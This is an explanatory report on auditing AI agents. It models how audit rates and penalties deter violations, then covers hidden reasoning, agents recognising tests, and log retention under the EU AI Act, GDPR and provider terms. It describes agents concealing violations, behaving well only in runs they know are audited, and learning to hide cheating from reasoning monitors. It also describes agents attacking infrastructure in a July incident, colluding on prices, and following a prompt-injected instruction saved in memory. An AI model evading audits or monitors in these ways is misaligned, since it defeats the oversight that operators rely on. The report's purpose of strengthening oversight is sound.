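Gans and Holden start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 account of law enforcement. A penalty deters misconduct if its expected size exceeds the gain, so authorities can inspect rarely if the penalty is large enough. A fine can't take more than a person has, but the provider of an AI agent writes its training objective and can therefore set a penalty much larger than the reward the agent stands to lose.

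The agent in the model chooses whether to violate the rules and how much effort to spend on concealment. The provider chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalise a violation it finds. The formula and numbers below are a simplified illustration, not Gans and Holden's own:

U = g − pdL − kc

U is the agent's expected payoff from a violation, compared with zero for following the rules. The violation gains the agent g, the probability of an audit is p, the chance that an audit finds the violation is d, and the penalty is L. The agent puts c units of effort into concealment, and each unit reduces U by k. Suppose d = 1/(1 + c), so an audit always finds an unconcealed violation, one unit of effort halves the chance, and three units cut it to a quarter.

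Let L be 100 and k be 1. If the provider audits 4% of runs, an unconcealed violation has an expected penalty of 4. One unit of concealment saves 2 and costs 1, so the agent uses it. Two more units would save only 1 and cost 2, so the agent stops at one. If the provider audits 16% of runs, those two extra units save 4 and still cost 2, so the agent adds them. In general, when pL exceeds k, the agent's best level of effort is √(pL/k) − 1, which rises with both the audit rate and the penalty.

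More auditing also makes violations less attractive. The expected penalty plus the burden of concealment is 3 when the provider audits 4% of runs and 7 when it audits 16%. Agents that stand to gain between 3 and 7 therefore stop violating, while those with more to gain continue and hide their violations more carefully. The table applies this to 10,000 runs in which the possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

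| Runs audited | Cost of a unit of concealment | Chance that an audit finds a violation | Violations | Detections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1 | 50% | 7,000 | 140 |
| 16% | 1 | 25% | 3,000 | 120 |
| 16% | 0.04 | 5% | 8,440 | 68 |

Quadrupling the audits cuts violations by more than half, but detections fall only from 140 to 120. In the last row, where concealment is easier, detections drop to 68 even though violations nearly triple. An operator who sees only the last column might think that conduct had improved. To check whether it had, the operator needs a separate estimate of how often an audit finds a violation when there is one, for example from runs with planted violations that are hidden about as well as real ones.

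### When rare audits are enough

Market Business News lists three conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in the model. Evidence of a violation must survive concealment, the agent must not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set a large enough penalty.

Suppose an audit has at least a 5% chance of detecting a violation whatever the agent does, because a mail server keeps its own record of every message. If the provider audits 1% of runs, a penalty above 20,000 outweighs any gain up to 10. But if the agent can erase all the evidence and lose only 2 from its gain, every agent with more than 2 to gain will commit the violation, and raising the penalty makes no difference. Keeping records where the agent can't alter them therefore helps to deter violations as well as to investigate them.

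The simple formula leaves out false alarms. If an audit wrongly penalises a harmless run with probability f, the penalty's deterrent effect falls to p(d − f)L. An auditor that found 5% of well-hidden violations and flagged 5.9% of harmless runs, the rate in Zhang and colleagues' final test, would be more likely to penalise a harmless run than a well-hidden violation. A larger penalty would then increase the incentive to commit well-hidden violations.

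The condition about secrecy also affects what an audit can measure. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, consider a company that audits a random share of runs, ε, and scales up the result. If it audits 20% of runs and finds ten violations, it estimates fifty in total. An agent that can tell which runs the company will audit can behave well in those and violate in the rest. The estimate is then too low by

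(1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the violation rates in unaudited and audited runs. In a constructed simulation of 500 runs, in which the agent knew which ones would be audited, it attempted a violation in 79.2% of them. The estimate was 0.0%, and even the upper end of its 95% confidence bound was only about 6%. Zhu and colleagues show that auditing more runs does not make the estimate valid while the leak remains.

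The evidence from real models is much weaker. GPT-4.1 mini followed planted instructions to act differently when it could see that an audit was under way, which produced a gap of 7.5 percentage points between unaudited and audited runs. Zhu and colleagues have not established that models do this without such instructions. They recommend auditing, where possible, after the agent has acted, when it can no longer change its behaviour in response, although an audit at that point can't prevent actions such as sending an email.

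Agents should not know which runs the provider will audit, but they may need to know that audits do catch violations. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical model of the July incident, attributes the attack to a combination of three things: agents expected scrutiny, they could reach the infrastructure, and no one detected them. It notes that agents that watched others attack for days without consequence would lower their estimate of the risk. In the model, the remedy that works whatever the agents believe is to put the record out of their reach.

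A slow penalty deters less too. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) includes an example in which a reviewer examines a block of n tasks and restricts the agent if any of them shows a warning sign. With one kind of misconduct, each task has a 3/5 chance of showing no sign. The arrangement deters a gain g if

g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L

where L is what the restriction costs the agent and δ is the weight it gives to a loss one period later. If δ is 0.9, reviewing one task deters gains of up to 36% of L. Waiting for three tasks raises this to 57%, because the reviewer has more evidence, but waiting for ten reduces it to 35%. The exact figures apply only to this protocol, but an operator who reviews logs monthly faces the same trade-off.

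### Credit for stopping

Penalties may work badly when an agent can't complete its task. If only completion earns credit, stopping earns nothing. If cheating might earn 10 points and the worst outcome is losing those points, cheating is the better choice unless detection is certain or concealment is difficult. Gans and Holden therefore propose giving credit for stopping, which reduces the gain from a violation.

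The credit needed depends on the penalty for being caught. With a 20% chance of detection and no penalty beyond the lost reward, cheating is worth 8 on average, ignoring the effort of concealment, so the credit for stopping would have to exceed 8. Adding a penalty of 20 lowers the value of cheating to 4, so a credit of 5 would be enough. But that credit would also make stopping more rewarding than an honest attempt on any solvable task where the agent's chance of honest success was below 50%. The grader therefore needs to check that stopping was justified, which may be hard if nobody knows whether the task has a solution.

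War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes an extreme case from the July incident, in which agents accepted that their own runs might end so that others could learn about a presumed grader. One reasoned, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The threat of losing a reward won't deter an agent that expects none, but credit for disclosing a problem would still give it a reason to stop.

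Evidence that credit changes behaviour is promising but limited. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* reports that telling a model it could earn partial credit led it to make genuine attempts in many runs it would otherwise have abandoned. None of those runs finished the task, and none cheated more. The rate of cheating had not detectably risen with the task's perceived difficulty, so the experiment shows that credit increased effort but not that it reduced cheating.

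OpenAI has studied a more direct form of disclosure, in which developers train an agent to flag its own misbehaviour. A flag would give an auditor an obvious place to start, but the absence of one would be reassuring only if the training also worked in situations unlike those the developers had tried.

### Whether real agents respond as the model supposes

Gans and Holden predict how agents will behave from a set of assumptions. They did not measure actual behaviour, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. The most questionable assumption is that an agent weighs gains and penalties according to the objective its provider wrote. A trained model may instead follow habits it learned from rewards and penalties in training, without calculating the odds of an audit. A company that buys a finished agent usually can't change the training objective anyway, so it can only tell the agent about the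 rules and the audits.

Experiments with such statements have given mixed results. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which they could pass the tests by cheating. A warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models in the registered experiment, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. Fear of detection alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the rule worked, although a third of the agents that cheated did consider in their reasoning whether they would be caught.

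Mentioning an auditor can also change what agents write. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents shared a chat channel whose rules restricted what they could post. When the agents were told that a human auditor reviewed the chat, they posted twice as often about their own tasks. Most of these posts reported a test that contradicted the instructions, and several addressed the "team lead". The agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating fell slightly in every condition, but that comparison was exploratory. An operator counting breaches of the channel's rules would have concluded that auditing made matters worse, even though the extra posts contained useful warnings.

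The effect of oversight also differs between models. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had models set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, under passive logging, a single request to revise, or a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded most to the request to revise, and GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. An operator who switches models should therefore test again whether its oversight works.

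*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) makes the broader objection that developers can penalise only the violations they notice, so training may teach a model to comply only when someone would notice a violation. The success of the one-sentence rule is only weak evidence against this, because the agents may have taken the sentence as a sign that someone would check.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

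Auditors often read an agent's recorded reasoning to learn its purpose, which the action log rarely shows. In a Harvard Business School study, described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), 20 models ran a simulated vending business for a year. Some agents refused refunds and agreed on prices with competitors. The lead researcher, Eugene Soltes, examined their reasoning and concluded that the misconduct was deliberate.

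METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) presents a prototype test of whether monitors can catch agents doing side tasks. Reasoning can make a system easier to monitor, but training can remove this advantage.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an honest attempt earns 3 points on average and a successful cheat earns 10. The developers then have the grader deduct 8 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly now earns 2 points, less than an honest attempt, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 10. Training can therefore teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

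*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites work from early 2025 by Baker and colleagues showing that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, describes the same result and adds other research in which models mostly disclosed their cheating less than 20% of the time. The cheating became more frequent during training, but disclosure did not increase to match.

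The obvious precaution is to withhold a model's reasoning from the grader. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it does not show reasoning to its automated graders during reinforcement learning, but also that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. If both statements are accurate, withholding the reasoning removes one source of pressure on it but does not guarantee that it stays informative. Grading only actions and answers may still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same model produces all three.

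Token costs can have a similar effect. The vending agents had to pay for the tokens they used, and their reasoning about refunds changed from careful weighing to quick dismissal. An auditor who finds little reasoning before a decision should check whether the agent had an incentive to save tokens before suspecting concealment.

Reasoning is likely to be most informative when the agent needs it to do the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a model can solve some tasks only if certain content appears in its reasoning. Planning a break-in over several days probably requires a lot of writing, but forwarding a contract requires almost none, so the email agent could send the contract without writing anything suspicious. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports that monitoring can falter in cases like this, where the reasoning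 is the main clue that something is wrong.

An auditor should therefore give more weight to an incriminating passage in an agent's reasoning than to the absence of one. If an agent writes that it has no permission to use a password and then uses it, the auditor can confirm the use in the action log, and the passage is good evidence that the agent had registered the restriction. Reasoning that never mentions the restriction is much weaker evidence that the agent had missed it.

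An auditor also needs the full text of the agents' reasoning. METR had this text, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute so that models could help read it. Someone with only the reasoning summaries that Codex provides could not have examined the agents' motives so closely.

### Agents that recognise a test

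Developers often judge an agent by its logs from tests, but these are a poor guide to how it behaves in real use if it can tell that it is being tested. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues whose title states that models "often know when they are being evaluated". *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* cites causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being tested than when they are not.

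A test log can also overstate an agent's misconduct, as happened in July. According to War on the Rocks, OpenAI calls an agent's reasoning about the evaluation itself "metagaming". The logged behavior may differ from what the agent would do in ordinary use, but an auditor can't assume that the log understates misconduct.

A change in how often an agent thinks it is being tested can look like a change in the agent itself. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs it believes are tests and 5% of other runs. If it recognises 60% of a developer's test runs as tests, it will misbehave in 2.6% of them. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 4.6% of real tasks, although the agent is the same. Reviewers might still find less misbehaviour in the deployment logs, because users' runs often get less scrutiny than test runs.

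An auditor should match the two by task, tools, permissions and monitor before comparing them. It also helps to separate runs in which the agent mentions a test in its reasoning from runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Any difference between these groups may be due to the tasks themselves, because agents may recognise the more contrived tasks more often, and those could be easier or harder to cheat on.

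More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditing model continue an existing session in the role of the same user. In one version, the auditing model only observes, to see what the agent does without pressure. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that tests confined to one session miss awareness of being tested that builds up over several sessions or in persistent memory. An agent might save a note that a certain kind of task is usually a test, then act on it weeks later. To detect this, an auditor would have to search the memory log for such notes and check in which later runs the agent recalled them.

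An agent's uncertainty about whether a task is real can also help its developer. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a developer who keeps an agent from knowing whether a task is a test, when the agent's goals may differ from the developer's. The agent may reveal those goals because it mistakes a test for a real task, or behave well on a real task because it might be a test. Both effects depend on the agent being unable to tell tests from real tasks, so a developer who makes tests more realistic should also check whether real tasks contain signs that no test has.

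## Who may keep and read the logs, and for how long?

Most of the checks described so far need the full text of prompts, memories and reasoning, often from weeks earlier. That text may also contain a patient's diagnosis, an unannounced merger or a working password. If the harness in the email scenario logged the attachment, the log would contain the stolen contracts, and anyone who broke into it could steal them again. Microsoft advises organisations to set clear "data contracts" that define what they capture and keep, balancing forensic needs against privacy and legal duties.

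### What each safeguard costs an investigation

Access limits leave the text intact but restrict who can read it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of the company's staff can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags one, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. But if reviewers open only flagged conversations, they won't find what the automated system missed. A company could let them read a small random sample of the unflagged ones under the same controls.

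Redaction removes sensitive details before storage, which protects them from later theft but also prevents investigators from recovering them. A filter that deleted every email address would delete the outsider's address, which links the web page to the stolen contracts. If each address were instead replaced with a consistent label, such as "address 7", the investigator could see that the address on the page matched the recipient's, but would not know whose it was.

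A program can also replace a detail with a hash, a code computed from it. An ordinary hash protects an email address poorly, because someone can hash every address in a company directory and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, such as those of text segments and server caches. An investigator who has the key can check whether a known address appears in the log but can't recover an address they don't already know. If the operator changes the key every month, a search across several months requires the key from each of them.

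Encryption keeps the full text recoverable. Shah and Kathrotia would put transcripts, tool arguments and other text that a reviewer may need in a separate store, protected by encryption or strict access limits, and leave only pointers and fingerprints in the main log. An investigator could then follow a run through the main log and request the text of a few steps. This works less well for a monitor that has to read every run, because the system must decrypt everything for it. Losing the encryption key would also make the evidence permanently unreadable.

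Separate storage also helps when requirements on deletion conflict. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* says that logs kept for compliance must be immutable, but a company may have a legal duty to erase personal data. If the hash chain contains only a keyed hash of the text, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. An auditor could still verify that the record existed but could no longer read what the model had been given.

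### How much space the logs take

Cost is a weak reason for discarding the basic records. At 512 bytes an event, a run of 1,000 events takes up about half a megabyte. Shah and Kathrotia calculate that a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. Keeping those records would take about 15 terabytes for 30 days and about 94 terabytes for six months.

Full text takes more space, especially if the harness logs the whole prompt at every model call. Each prompt repeats the history so far, so a run of 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens would store about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes at four bytes a token. Storing each new piece once and referring to it by its fingerprint would take only 0.4 megabytes.

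Screenshots are the main exception. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them across 1,000 transfers would take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of storage. They suggest cropping the images or storing only the changes between them. Cropping removes private material that happened to be on the screen, but it may also remove a planted instruction.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank could not afford to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its customers. They recommend recording less detail and point out that network engineers log as few as one packet in 1,000. An operator who copies this approach should sample whole runs rather than individual steps. If a system kept each step independently with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of keeping both the step where an agent read a web page and the step where it sent an email as a result would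 be one in a million.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Most of these are AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I), or AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III).

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or memories. It lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the level of traceability has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a company could argue that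 a fairly sparse log is enough.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put the system on the market under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (quoted in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Under both articles, other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

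None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the change appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and would take effect three days later. Guidance that gives August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems is out of date.

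Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the logging rules for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Many generative AI systems will never have these duties. They probably wouldn't apply to Dana's email agent, because looking up a supplier's opening hours is not a high-risk purpose. A company that used the same agent to rank job applicants would probably have to keep logs. A company that sold the agent as a recruitment tool would normally be the provider under the Act, even if it rented the underlying model from someone else. It should therefore keep its own logs for the six months and not rely on the model company's copy.

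### Limits under data protection law

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, applies to personal data in a log whether or not the system is high-risk. Its data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The company must also be able to show that it complies.

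The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. *How long should personal data be held*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, confirms this and tells organisations to take account of any other legal duties. Once the AI Act's duties apply, they will give a company a reason to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months. A company whose system is not high-risk has to find its own justification for how long it keeps logs, such as the time it usually takes to discover an attack.

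A single retention period for the whole log is unlikely to meet both legal requirements and investigators' needs. A company might keep full text for 60 days and the smaller records, with keyed hashes in place of names, for a year. It is harder to set a period for the conversation turns that led to a saved memory, because an auditor needs them for as long as the memory exists. If the agent never deletes its memories, the company would have to keep those turns indefinitely, which would be hard to reconcile with storage limitation. Giving memories an expiry date would ease this problem.

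The GDPR also restricts the use of data for new purposes. A company that keeps prompts to investigate attacks can't assume it may also use them to rank its employees.

### What model providers keep

Model providers set their own retention periods within these laws. The table compares OpenAI's API terms with those in two Anthropic documents, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and the more technical *API and data retention*.

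| Arrangement | Prompts and replies | What may last longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, standard | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Data that the law requires or that OpenAI needs to prevent harm; saved conversations, until someone deletes them |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None in those logs | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material; data from features that the arrangement doesn't cover |
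| Anthropic, standard | Deleted within 30 days | Flagged content, up to 2 years; classifier scores for it, up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, zero data retention | None after the model has replied | Flagged content, up to 2 years; safety classifier results; data from features that the arrangement doesn't cover |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | 30 days, unless Anthropic has authorised zero retention | Flagged content and data that the law requires |

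The standard periods are upper limits to protect customers' privacy, whereas the AI Act requires at least six months to protect evidence. An investigator can't assume that a provider still has a prompt on day 29, particularly as Anthropic, according to its technical page, does not retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models.

One company's products can also keep records for very different periods. For business customers that use its compliance service, Anthropic keeps transcripts of some sessions in Claude Code and its Cowork app for six years by default. It keeps transcripts from its managed agents until the customer deletes them. An investigator therefore needs to know which product and settings the agent was using.

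Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for Covered Models since 9 June 2026, because zero data retention makes it hard to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another approach, which the company is trying. The customer stores the content, an automated system looks for patterns in it, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any risk.

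OpenAI's approach suits an honest customer whose agent has misbehaved, since the customer can investigate its own records and choose what to share. It is weaker when the customer is the suspect, because the suspect then holds the evidence, though OpenAI can still act on the alert. OpenAI's terms partly address this by letting it, after written notice, retain and read flagged content from specific customers when it is investigating severe risks.

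### Incidents that outlast the records

Thirty days can be too short a time to keep logs, as the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows. The outside investigators finished their last visit to OpenAI on 16 August 2026. By then, a 30-day log would have reached back only to 17 July, four days after the end of the period they were examining. They could read the transcripts because OpenAI had kept its internal records for longer.

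A saved memory can lengthen the gap further. Suppose Dana's email agent reads the supplier's page on 2 March 2026 and saves the hidden instruction. On 20 April it follows the instruction and emails a contract to the outsider, and on 6 May the company finds out. If the company relies on a provider that deletes prompts after 30 days, the provider still has the April session but deleted the March one on 1 April. The investigator can therefore trace the instruction to the agent's memory, but not to the supplier's page.

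A six-month log would still contain both sessions. If the company had found out on 1 June, the provider would no longer have had a copy of either, and some discoveries take even longer, as the notification about Australia's Medicare portal did. With zero retention, the provider would normally have had nothing to give the investigator on any of these dates.

A company that needs to keep logs for a long time should store them itself and practise retrieving them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

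### Evidence in several organisations

Even a company with good logs rarely has all the evidence. In the email run, the model provider may have the prompts and its classifiers' results. Dana's company, the deployer, has the harness's action log, the approvals and usually the memory, since Anthropic's memory tool stores its files on the customer's side. The mail service has a record of whether the message arrived, and the supplier's web host may have an earlier version of the page.

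Each organisation deletes its records on its own schedule. OpenAI says that when an agent sends data to a third party's tool server, that server's retention policy applies. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company holds any retained content, so an investigator would need to request it from that company, not Anthropic. But Anthropic handles the retained data for Claude Platform on AWS, another service in Amazon's cloud, so the investigator has to know which service the agent used.

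The investigator has to find out who holds each record, show a right to see it and match identifiers that may differ between organisations. Suppose the company notices the theft on day 18. If it needs a week to work out which cloud account the agent used, and the provider needs another week to check that the request is legitimate, it is already day 32. Waiting for the provider's reply before asking the mail service would lose more time. The company should ask every organisation at once to preserve its records, and settle access later.

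A provider may delete logs even if a customer asks it to keep them, because the providers' published exceptions to deletion cover legal requirements and their own safety work. A deployer can reduce this risk by requiring in its contracts that providers preserve logs on request. It can also record each provider's request identifiers, so that the provider can find the right records without searching a full day of logs.

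Some organisations divide evidence to protect privacy. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system of agent identities that links each agent to a legally verified owner and splits the information between two public agencies. This makes it harder for either agency to track people by itself, but an investigator who wants to identify an owner has to compel each agency separately, and other organisations may delete their logs during the two legal procedures.
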